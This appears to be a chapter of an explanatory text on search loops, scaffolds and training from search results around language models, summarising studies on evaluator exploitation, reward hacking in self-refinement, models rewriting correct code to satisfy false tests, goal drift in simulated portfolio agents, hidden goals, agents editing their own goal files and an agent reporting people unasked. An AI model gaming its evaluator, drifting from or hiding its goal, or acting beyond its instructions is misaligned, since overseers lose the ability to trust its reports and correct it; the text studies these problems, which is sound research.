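*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) lowers the scores of individual answers that the evaluator may be misjudging, rather than limiting every answer equally. The method trains a small network on the model's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts well for familiar answers and badly for strange ones, so a large error warns that the score may be unreliable. The loop subtracts a multiple of this error from each score and then selects an answer as usual.

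In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. One long, neatly numbered solution mistakenly gave Raymond half of David's amount and answered 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 solutions, but it fell to 996th after the penalty.

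The team trained the small network only on GSM8K, then tested all three ways of selecting on GSM8K and two harder sets. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
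| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, the loop did best when it picked the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. The wrong laundry solution also failed to follow the required format, so some of the improvement may come from selecting properly formatted answers. A preference for familiar answers makes sense for school maths, but it could hurt results in research, where the best answer may be unlike anything the model usually writes.

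### Checkers that pass wrong programs

Some evaluators, such as test suites, only accept or reject. A loop can keep sampling programs until one passes the tests, but the tests may accept a wrong program (a false positive). *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, regardless of the compute budget.

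Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability $p$, and the tests accept every correct program and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The first program to pass is correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Stroebl and colleagues give rough figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. About 58% of the tasks are easy, with $p = 0.87$, and the rest are hard, with $p = 0.13$. The value of $f$ is 0.25. Passing programs are then correct 96% of the time on easy tasks but only 37% of the time on hard ones. Overall accuracy is 56% with one attempt and 72% with unlimited resampling, which would reach 100% if the tests were perfect.

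A pass also means less after earlier failures, because those failures suggest that the task is hard:

| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

The right time to stop depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a false positive does as much harm as a correct program does good, the loop in this example should make at most two attempts. If the harm is twice as large, the loop should make only one attempt, and if it is ten times as large, the loop shouldn't run at all.

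To measure false positives in practice, the study used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained no decimals. Weaker models produced false positives more often, so many of them could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any amount of resampling. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, although considerably higher for some models.

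Those models are old, but the cap applies to any model that sometimes writes incorrect programs that pass the tests. Loops built around a proof checker avoid the cap because $f$ is practically zero.

### When the score goes back into the prompt

In the loops above, the model doesn't receive its scores. In iterative repair, however, it receives criticism of its last attempt, so it can adapt to the evaluator's flaws even if the controller never compares candidates.

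Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a language model acted as judge, scoring an essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Another copy then rewrote the essay, and the two copies repeated this for five rounds. Three people also rated every version using the same criteria, and no rater saw two versions from the same series.

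With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where the judge and the human raters both found continued improvement. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so poor judgement alone can't explain the inflated scores. The inflation depended on the judge having followed the revisions.

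The team also varied whether the writer and judge could see one previous round or three. When both saw the same history, there was a clear gap between the judge and the raters, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, since the mismatched pairs saw more in total than the pairs limited to one round each. The team suspects that two copies of the same model with the same context tend to misread the criteria in the same way.

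GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human ratings rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old and the sample of essays was small, so the size of the effect may not hold for newer models or other essays. It still seems like an easy precaution to have a fresh copy of the model, with no access to the conversation, score the final version.

### Recent models and faulty tests

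Newer models can also go wrong in feedback loops, at least when the feedback is false. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both from 2025), on 184 programming problems. They swapped the expected answers of two tests in each problem. At each turn, a model wrote a program, saw one test it had failed, and tried again. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were really correct.

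All six models became less accurate over the turns. In one case, a model wrote a first program that passed every hidden test, then rewrote it to satisfy one of the false tests and failed most of the hidden ones. Most models' accuracy fell furthest at the first revision. Claude's kept falling after that, although it kept improving on problems with correct tests. GPT-5 tended to break its program after a false test and repair it after a true one.

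Few of the models' changes looked like obvious cheating, and writing the expected answer directly into the code was relatively rare. For most models, 40% to 70% of the errors were what the team calls semantic drifting, in which the program breaks the original specification or solves a different problem. GPT-5 classified the errors, and it agreed with people on 47 of 50 examples.

The team calls this reward hacking, but much of it could come from the model treating wrong tests as correct. A careful programmer who saw a failing test might also wonder whether they had misunderstood the problem. Either way, the loop replaces correct programs with wrong ones. A controller could prevent some of this by storing every version and returning the one that passes the most tests, provided most of the tests are right.

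Training can make models more resistant. Adding examples with false feedback to the training of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, cut the number of such errors from 855 to 85. Its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the turns, while the accuracy of the version without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. However, the model trained with them was slightly less accurate on a separate benchmark, apparently because it had also become slower to accept correct feedback.

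### Exploitation without intent

None of these loops changed the model's weights while they ran. In best-of-N, the model also had no information about its scores, so it could not have aimed at the evaluator's weaknesses. The laundry solution was a well-presented answer with an ordinary mistake, and the loop picked it out of a thousand. Someone reading the solution for signs of deception would find none, because the exploitation happened during selection.

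In a feedback loop, the model sees the evaluator's criticism, so it is harder to rule out that the model is exploiting the evaluator on purpose. But shared misunderstandings are enough to explain the inflated essay scores, and trust in the tests many of the broken programs. Changing the evaluator or limiting the selection is therefore a sensible first response, whatever the model's motives.

A model that deliberately manipulated its evaluator would be a further problem. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The usual remedies might also fail. For example, a stopping point calibrated on honest mistakes could be far too late if the model writes some answers specifically to fool the evaluator.

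## Is a wrapped model easier to inspect and to test for safety?

A scaffold passes text from one model call to the next, and anyone with access to the logs can read it. It might therefore be easier to tell what a system is trying to do from a chain of calls than from one large network. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) bases a case for safety on this idea.

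### Beliefs, desires and plans as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agent" for a language model inside a scaffold that stores beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. The scaffold adds each new observation to the beliefs, then prompts the model for a plan that serves the desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on GPT-3.5. Each character has a written backstory, a record of what it has observed and a plan for the day. One of them, Sam Moore, starts a day with the goal of running in a local election and spends it asking the neighbours for votes, and anyone could find out why by reading his files.

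They argue that this design eases three problems. The first is reward misspecification, in which developers write a formula that fails to capture what they want. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over. A language agent would receive the instruction in English, and its model has enough common sense to distinguish flipping the brick from stacking it.

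This works best for agents whose only goal is a sentence. Most search loops also have an evaluator, which can go wrong just as the Lego reward did. A loop that sampled thousands of plans and kept the one that raised the underside highest could still flip the brick, whatever the prompt said. Developers also use reward formulas to train the model itself, and writing the goal in English doesn't remove the errors this can introduce. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that training on human approval tends to make models sycophantic, adjusting their answers to suit the user.

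Another problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a wrong goal that still produces good results in training. In one case, agents learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents turned out to value collecting keys for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to treat keys only as a means of opening chests. The grid experiment with GPT-OSS-20B only partly supports this, since the model sometimes collected a key that had become useless.

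Written goals can also be ambiguous. A user of AutoGPT, an early language agent, asked it to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. According to the user, it then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. The instruction didn't specify whether to report them, and people would disagree about whether doing so was helpful or overstepping.

The third problem is opacity, because nobody can fully explain how a large network reaches its outputs. But a reviewer can read a language agent's plan and stated reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network producing the plan remains opaque. They compare language agents to people, whose neurons are also hard to interpret but whose behaviour usually makes sense once we know what they believe and want.

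### How much would this reduce the risk?

The paper concludes that language agents are a reason to lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe by about a factor of ten. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the chance that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if someone builds it. Each claim in the table assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
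|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two examples reduce the risk by factors of about 200 and five, so "about ten" is a rough figure between them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer the numbers only as illustrations. The reductions also reflect their judgement that developers will choose language agents over other designs because these agents are capable, easy to use and easy to understand.

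All three reductions assume that the written goals and plans govern what the agent does, so they all fail if that assumption is false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the text is a poor guide to the agent's behavior, and that the risk in that case stays at 10%. The overall risk is then about 2%, even with the large reductions. Most of that comes from the case where the text is misleading, so reducing the risk further in the case where it is accurate would barely lower the total.

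### Does the text carry the reasoning?

A commenter on the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how fully text could capture a person's real beliefs and desires. People who write down their goals still act on much that they never wrote down. A model's weights likewise contain far more than the agent's memory file. The commenter also asked what would happen as the world changed and the model's training went out of date.

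In the published version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer a similar question with the example of an agent that mines the seabed, out of contact with people, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might carry on mining, but point out that people might too. They expect that the agent's written reasoning would still explain the decision.

A harder case is a model that has its own goals and writes plans that secretly serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that this would work. They argue that the model has no information that its answers are steering an agent, so it has no reason to mislead. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them.

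Current agents often do have that information, because their prompts describe the job and the available tools. If training has put a hidden goal in the weights, every call starts with it, so separate calls could work towards it without notes or other communication.

The paper suggests that a trusted model could grade each plan for danger, and that the scaffold could allow an action only if ten copies of the agent's model recommended the same plan. Requiring ten copies to agree protects well against chance errors. If each copy independently proposed a certain bad plan 1% of the time, all ten would agree on it once in $10^{20}$ tries. But if the bad plan reflects something the model learned in training, all ten copies may well propose it. A different model is a better check, provided it can understand the plan.

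There is also evidence that written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes changed their answers to match a hint in the prompt, such as the user's guess, and then explained those answers without mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make this mistake when they tried similar ones.

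But an agent that reads emails and web pages constantly comes across other people's opinions. On the 2026 sycophancy test described below, none of the five models resisted the user's opinion more than half the time when answering directly. So opinions in a prompt still affect newer models, though the test didn't measure whether the models' reasoning mentioned the influence.

Words can also affect a model in ways that a human reader wouldn't expect. One critic of scaffolded models pointed to "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave unpredictably. The critic also worried that harmful training data could give an innocent-looking phrase a dangerous effect. There is little evidence of this in agents. Newer models don't have those glitches, and the critic spent a few hours looking for such a phrase in a simple scaffold without finding one.

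Readable plans are more useful for catching bad behaviour than for ruling it out. If an agent writes that it will delete the backups before anyone notices, its overseers have good reason to stop it. A plan that looks harmless is weaker evidence that the agent will behave well, especially if the model was rewarded in training for writing plans that look harmless.

### Readable parts are easy to change

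The same critic argued that a modular design makes it easier for an agent to modify itself. A scaffold may keep the goal in one line of a file, where it is easier to edit than a goal stored in billions of weights. This helps a developer who wants to correct the goal, but an agent with permission to write to its own files could also change its goal, prompts or memory settings. Designers can prevent the simplest cases by denying the agent access to its own code and logs, but that is awkward for coding agents, whose job is to edit code.

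The critic also worried about who builds scaffolds. Writing one takes far less money and expertise than training a model, and programmers tend to copy the ones that work best. The critic feared this would favour scaffolds that are effective at pursuing goals, such as making money, over safer ones. A clearly labelled goal file offers little protection if someone writes a harmful goal in it.

### Drift from a goal in the prompt

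An agent can also move away from its goal without anyone editing the goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 as managers of a simulated share portfolio. The prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles then pushed the agent towards profit but never directly told it to change its goal.

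The team compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and pressed to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. The most effective messages appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for example by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

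In a harder version, which resembled the problem of the keys and chests, the agent had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters as a step towards cutting emissions, then return to its original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought in 240 runs. In the hardest setting, however, it kept many of the high-emission shares it should have sold, scoring 0.72 out of 1 for this kind of drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

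The team then looked for the cause of the drift. Long stretches of a repeated token had little effect, so the length of the text alone was probably not the cause. Drift increased when the context contained many examples of the agent giving meaningless replies. When the team cleared the context but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the earlier phase. Arike and colleagues concluded that the agents were probably copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although many individual comparisons weren't statistically significant.

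The goal remained in the prompt throughout, so a reviewer who read only the prompt would have missed the drift. Asking each agent to state its goal at the end of the run worked better, because the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to describe a mixed or different goal. This is encouraging for detecting accidental drift, but an agent that was hiding its goal could give a false answer.

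Compared with one long conversation, a scaffold can reduce accidental drift by starting fresh calls and restating the goal. It is unclear how much newer models need this. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

### Do safety scores survive a scaffold?

Developers also rely on standard safety tests, which usually send a question straight to the model and score the reply. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured whether those scores still hold when the model works inside a scaffold. The study ran six models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) on four benchmarks:

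- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias, where the right answer is sometimes that the passage doesn't say;
- TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions;
- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 prompts on which a model should refuse harmful requests but answer those that only sound harmful;
- a set of 500 sycophancy questions, in which the user reveals an opinion and the model should resist echoing it.

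Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for problems such as bias and falsehood, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the task into sub-questions, separate calls answered them, and a final call combined the results.

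Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance and added the sycophancy questions later. After exclusions, including all of Gemini's sycophancy results, 60,112 scored answers remained.

| Method | Safe answers | Change from direct answers, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
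| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

ReAct and the critic each produced a change of less than two points, which counted as practically no change under the plan. Map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

A scaffold's average effect can be small even when its effect on some questions is large. The critic scaffold lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, and raised it from 83.5% to 87.6% on TruthfulQA.

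Map-reduce also had mixed effects. It scored 19.3 points lower than direct answering on TruthfulQA and about eight points lower on BBQ, but 8.4 points higher on the refusal prompts. Part of that improvement came from refusing fewer harmless requests, but some models also refused fewer harmful ones. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the unsafe prompts when answering directly but only 83.2% under map-reduce.

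### The missing answer options

Gringras recorded 723 calls within map-reduce to see what each received. Of the 150 original questions, 75 contained recognisable answer options. The calls that answered the sub-questions almost never received these options, though the final call did. Much of the work therefore went into answering a different question from the one in the test.

When Gringras restored the answer options in every call, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, the scaffold recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2. It recovered none for Llama 4. Restoring the options also changed the wording of the prompts, so these figures don't exactly isolate the effect of the options. Still, much of the lower score probably reflects lost information rather than worse values, though a biased or false answer harms the user equally in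 either case.

This supports part of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case. The calls exchanged plain text, so a researcher could find where the options disappeared and test a repair. The logs were less useful for working out why the repair had no effect on Llama 4.

### Format and wording

Since map-reduce had turned multiple-choice questions into something closer to open-ended ones, Gringras measured the effect of format separately. Five models answered 220 questions in both forms, either directly or through a scaffold that gave every call the full question. The table shows the safety tests, along with MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

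| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format thus moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Code scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. The format also changed which model looked safest, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions and Claude Opus 4.6 the least sycophantic on open-ended ones.

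The instructions inside a scaffold can also change safety scores considerably, even when its structure stays the same. In a separate experiment, Gringras kept the same chain of four calls and changed only how strongly the prompts told the model to look for bias or misconceptions. Compared with direct answers, the strongest instructions about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22 points. Much of the loss came from models answering that they couldn't tell, even though the answer was in the passage. The strongest instructions about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points.

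### One scaffold, opposite effects

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce barely changed the average, but it had large and opposite effects on two of the models:

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, direct | Resisted, map-reduce | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
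| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

One possible explanation is that some models copied the user's politics or opinions into the sub-questions. Claude did so on about half the questions, and Llama on about a quarter. Answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the sub-questions mentioned such views and 60.3% when they didn't. This is only a correlation, and the final call received the user's original message in every case.

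Claude Opus 4.6 had also helped to build the test software, which could have biased its results. Map-reduce still lowered the average safety score across the other models by 5.6 points.

These scaffolds changed what the model read and how it divided the work, but none selected among many candidates, as best-of-N and tree search do. The ReAct agent also had no web access and used a tool in only about a quarter of its recorded runs. Gringras didn't test deception, cyberattacks or help with weapons, so we can't infer from the 7.3-point drop how much a search loop would raise the risk of a catastrophe. The drop is still good evidence that a bare model's score may not hold inside a scaffold.

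### What a test result covers

The scaffold also affects the results of ability tests. This matters for safety because developers may release a model on the grounds that it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points, or by 14 if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. One scaffold had a different web tool, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

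A safety result therefore applies to the specific configuration tested, including the model, prompts, evaluator, controller and budget. Changing any of these can change the result.

Testers can use the N-fold cap to estimate how far results from testing single answers apply to best-of-N. Suppose they read 3,000 answers and find none harmful. They can then be 95% confident that the model gives harmful answers less than about 0.1% of the time on similar questions. If someone uses the model in a best-of-64 loop whose evaluator scores harmful answers highest, the rate could reach about 6%.

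To guarantee a rate below 0.1% for that loop, the testers would need about 192,000 harmless single answers. Running the loop itself 3,000 times would take the same number of model calls, but the result would apply only to the evaluator they used. The test of single answers covers any evaluator, as long as N is no more than 64 and the prompts are similar.

This method is impractical for tree search. Ten best-of-four choices in a row raise the cap to about a million, so the same guarantee would require about three billion harmless answers. Testers would have to run the search itself instead. They would also have to run a scaffold such as map-reduce, because it gives the model prompts that the original test didn't include.

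Gringras recommends testing models in both question formats and in at least one scaffold that breaks tasks up, and checking that safety instructions reach every model call. Leading developers already use scaffolds to test for dangerous capabilities, but they usually report standard safety benchmark results for the model alone. Gringras also advises against basing a release decision on one combined safety score. In the study, such a score had an estimated reliability of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88.

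No developer can test every loop in advance, since anyone with access to a model can write a new loop in an afternoon. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of nearly identical requests, and close the account. It loses that option once it publishes the weights, so testing with strong search loops before release matters most for models that people can download.

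## What changes when the results of search are trained into the model?

A best-of-64 loop generates 64 answers every time someone asks a question, and tree search can require far more computation. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025) lists this heavy use of computation as a drawback of reasoning systems built on tree search. Developers can avoid some of it by training the model on answers that a search has found, so that it gives them on the first attempt. After this training, the model is no longer a plain heuristic core.

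### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber named this method expert iteration in 2017, in work on the board game Hex. The search is the expert and the network is its apprentice:

1. A search loop built around the current model works through a set of problems.
2. The developer keeps the answers or moves that the search preferred.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce them without search.
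4. The improved model guides the next search, which starts from better proposals and finds better answers.

Suppose the loop is best-of-4 with a perfect checker, and the model learns to reproduce the loop's output exactly. If the model was right with probability $p_0$ at the start, then after $k$ rounds it is right with probability

$$p_k = 1-(1-p_0)^{4^k}$$

A model that starts with a 5% success rate reaches 19%, then 56%, then 96%. After three rounds, a single call does as well as best-of-64 did at the start. Under the formula, a model with $p_0 = 0$ never improves. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, though, and what a model learns from one problem can help it with another, so a problem it couldn't solve in the first round may be solvable in the third.

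AlphaZero is the best-known example. Before each move in its games against itself, it ran 800 simulations, and the number of visits to each move served as a corrected version of the network's first instinct. For instance, the network might give three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while the search spends 160, 80 and 560 visits on them. The network then trains towards 20%, 10% and 70%. It also learns to predict the result of the game. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing, training minimises

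$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the final result, $v$ is the network's prediction of it, $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that went to move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the network's probability for that move. Silver and colleagues reported that the chess version started from random weights and overtook Stockfish after four hours, using thousands of specialised chips. The rules of chess settle who won each game, so the cycle could keep correcting the network's mistaken evaluations.

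### Four rounds of rStar-Math

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran this cycle on 747,000 maths problems with known answers. An earlier system, rStar, had searched without training an evaluator. According to Wei and colleagues, its scaffold gave a second small model part of a solution to complete, and accepted the solution if the two models' answers matched.

In rStar-Math, a step gains a point each time a solution that passes through it reaches the right answer, and loses one each time the answer is wrong. A step with four successes in five tries averages 0.6. For each problem, the generator trains on the two correct solutions with the highest averages. The evaluator trains on pairs of good and bad steps, because the averages are too noisy to serve as exact scores.

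| Round | Model that generated the training data | Olympiad-level training problems solved | New model alone, MATH | New model with search, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 58.8% | |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 236 billion parameters | 21.0% | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | Round 1 model, 7 billion parameters | 56.0% | 73.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | Round 2 model and evaluator | 62.2% | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| 4 | Round 3 model and evaluator | 80.6% | 78.4% | 89.4% |

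By the last round, the system with search had gained 30.6 points over the original model, and the model alone had gained 19.6, so about two thirds of the improvement was in the weights. Improving the evaluator helped the system with search more than improving the generator did. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round generator and gave it the final evaluator, the score on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Using the final generator as well added another 2.4 points.

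Tree search also produced better training data than plain sampling. The team trained the original model on correct solutions chosen in three ways. The model scored 72.4% on MATH after training on randomly chosen solutions, 73.4% with those a verifier had ranked highest among 32 samples, and 78.4% with those from the tree search. All of these solutions ended in the right answer, so the difference probably comes from the quality of the steps.

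According to the paper's abstract, the method works without distillation from superior models. That is hard to reconcile with the first round, where a model more than 30 times larger generated the training data. The small model did score higher than the larger one on MATH in round three (75.8% against 75.3%), so the later gains weren't just copying. The number of solved Olympiad problems rose partly because the team gave unsolved ones at least 64 extra tries in the last round. Training also slightly lowered the accuracy of the model alone on grade-school problems, from 91.6% to 89.7%.

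### Learning from the dead ends

rStar-Math trains its generator on successful paths, and the tree stays in the scaffold. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on the searches themselves, mistakes included. Their task was Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target can be any number from 10 to 100. Conventional programs using 12 search strategies wrote out 500,000 searches as text, with each state they visited, each return to an earlier state and each check against the target. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target.

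A small model trained from scratch on these texts solved 51.3% of problems with new sets of numbers. An identical model trained only on the best solution to every problem solved 25.7%, although its training data contained far more correct solutions (500,000 against 285,000). The comparison favors the first model because a problem counted as solved if the right path appeared anywhere in the output, and a search can try many paths, though trying many paths is also the purpose of searching. The first model scored only slightly below the average of the conventional programs, even though it had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, which was done automatically for those programs.

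Gandhi and colleagues then used expert iteration. They sampled 100,000 successful searches from the model, trained it on them, and repeated this until it stopped improving. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for correct and short searches. The resulting models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

The internal-search chess model from Google DeepMind learned from written-out trees in a similar way. Today's reasoning models mostly get there without such examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies problems with checkable answers, samples a group of answers to each, and makes the better ones more likely. DeepSeek used a version that compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

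$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. The model will learn, without anyone asking for it, a behavior that turns up more often in right answers, such as checking a result by a second method.

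According to DeepSeek's report on R1, this is roughly what happened with R1-Zero, a version that was given no worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its work and change approach. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such a model generates ideas, evaluates them and controls when to stop within one call, so the generator, evaluator and controller share the same weights.

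### New ability or better odds?

If all eight answers in a group are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries, even a group of 16 contains a right answer only 1.6% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the coverage of models before and after RLVR. The trained models had higher coverage with one sample, but the base models usually overtook them with dozens or hundreds of samples.

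An invented example with two problems shows how both results can hold:

| | Easier problem, one sample | Harder problem, one sample | Average, one sample | Average coverage, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Training made the model much more reliable on the easier problem, but it also concentrated the model's answers on fewer approaches, and the approach that solves the harder problem nearly disappeared. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could instead extend coverage. The 236-billion-parameter teacher in rStar-Math's first round is therefore more important than it looks.

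*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) instead changes how answers are sampled from a base model, without further training. It samples whole answers in proportion to $p(y)^\alpha$ rather than $p(y)$, with $\alpha = 4$ in the main tests. This favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability, but it differs from sharpening the distribution for each token separately. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while another has probability 0.6 and leads to six answers with an overall probability of 0.1 each. Raising the word probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the second word a probability of about 84%. Doing the same with the answer probabilities gives the first word about 98%.

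Listing every possible answer is infeasible, so the scaffold approximates this distribution by repeatedly rewriting part of an answer and accepting or rejecting the change according to the model's own probabilities. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on MATH from about 50% to 75%, compared with 79% for the same model after reinforcement learning on MATH problems. On HumanEval's programming tasks, which that training had not covered, the scaffold did slightly better than reinforcement learning. It used no checker or reward model, but it needed several times as many tokens per question.

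There are good replies to both papers. High coverage can come from luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue's team read some of the solutions to guard against this. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a sample only if its reasoning was also correct. By that count, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME even with many samples. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. After longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some kinds of puzzle that the base model failed to solve however often it was sampled.

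Karan and Du's method can only strengthen preferences the model already has. If a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, a higher $\alpha$ makes the wrong answer more likely still, much as extra votes do in self-consistency. The method also matched one modest training run on school maths, which is weak evidence of how it compares with the far larger runs behind current models.

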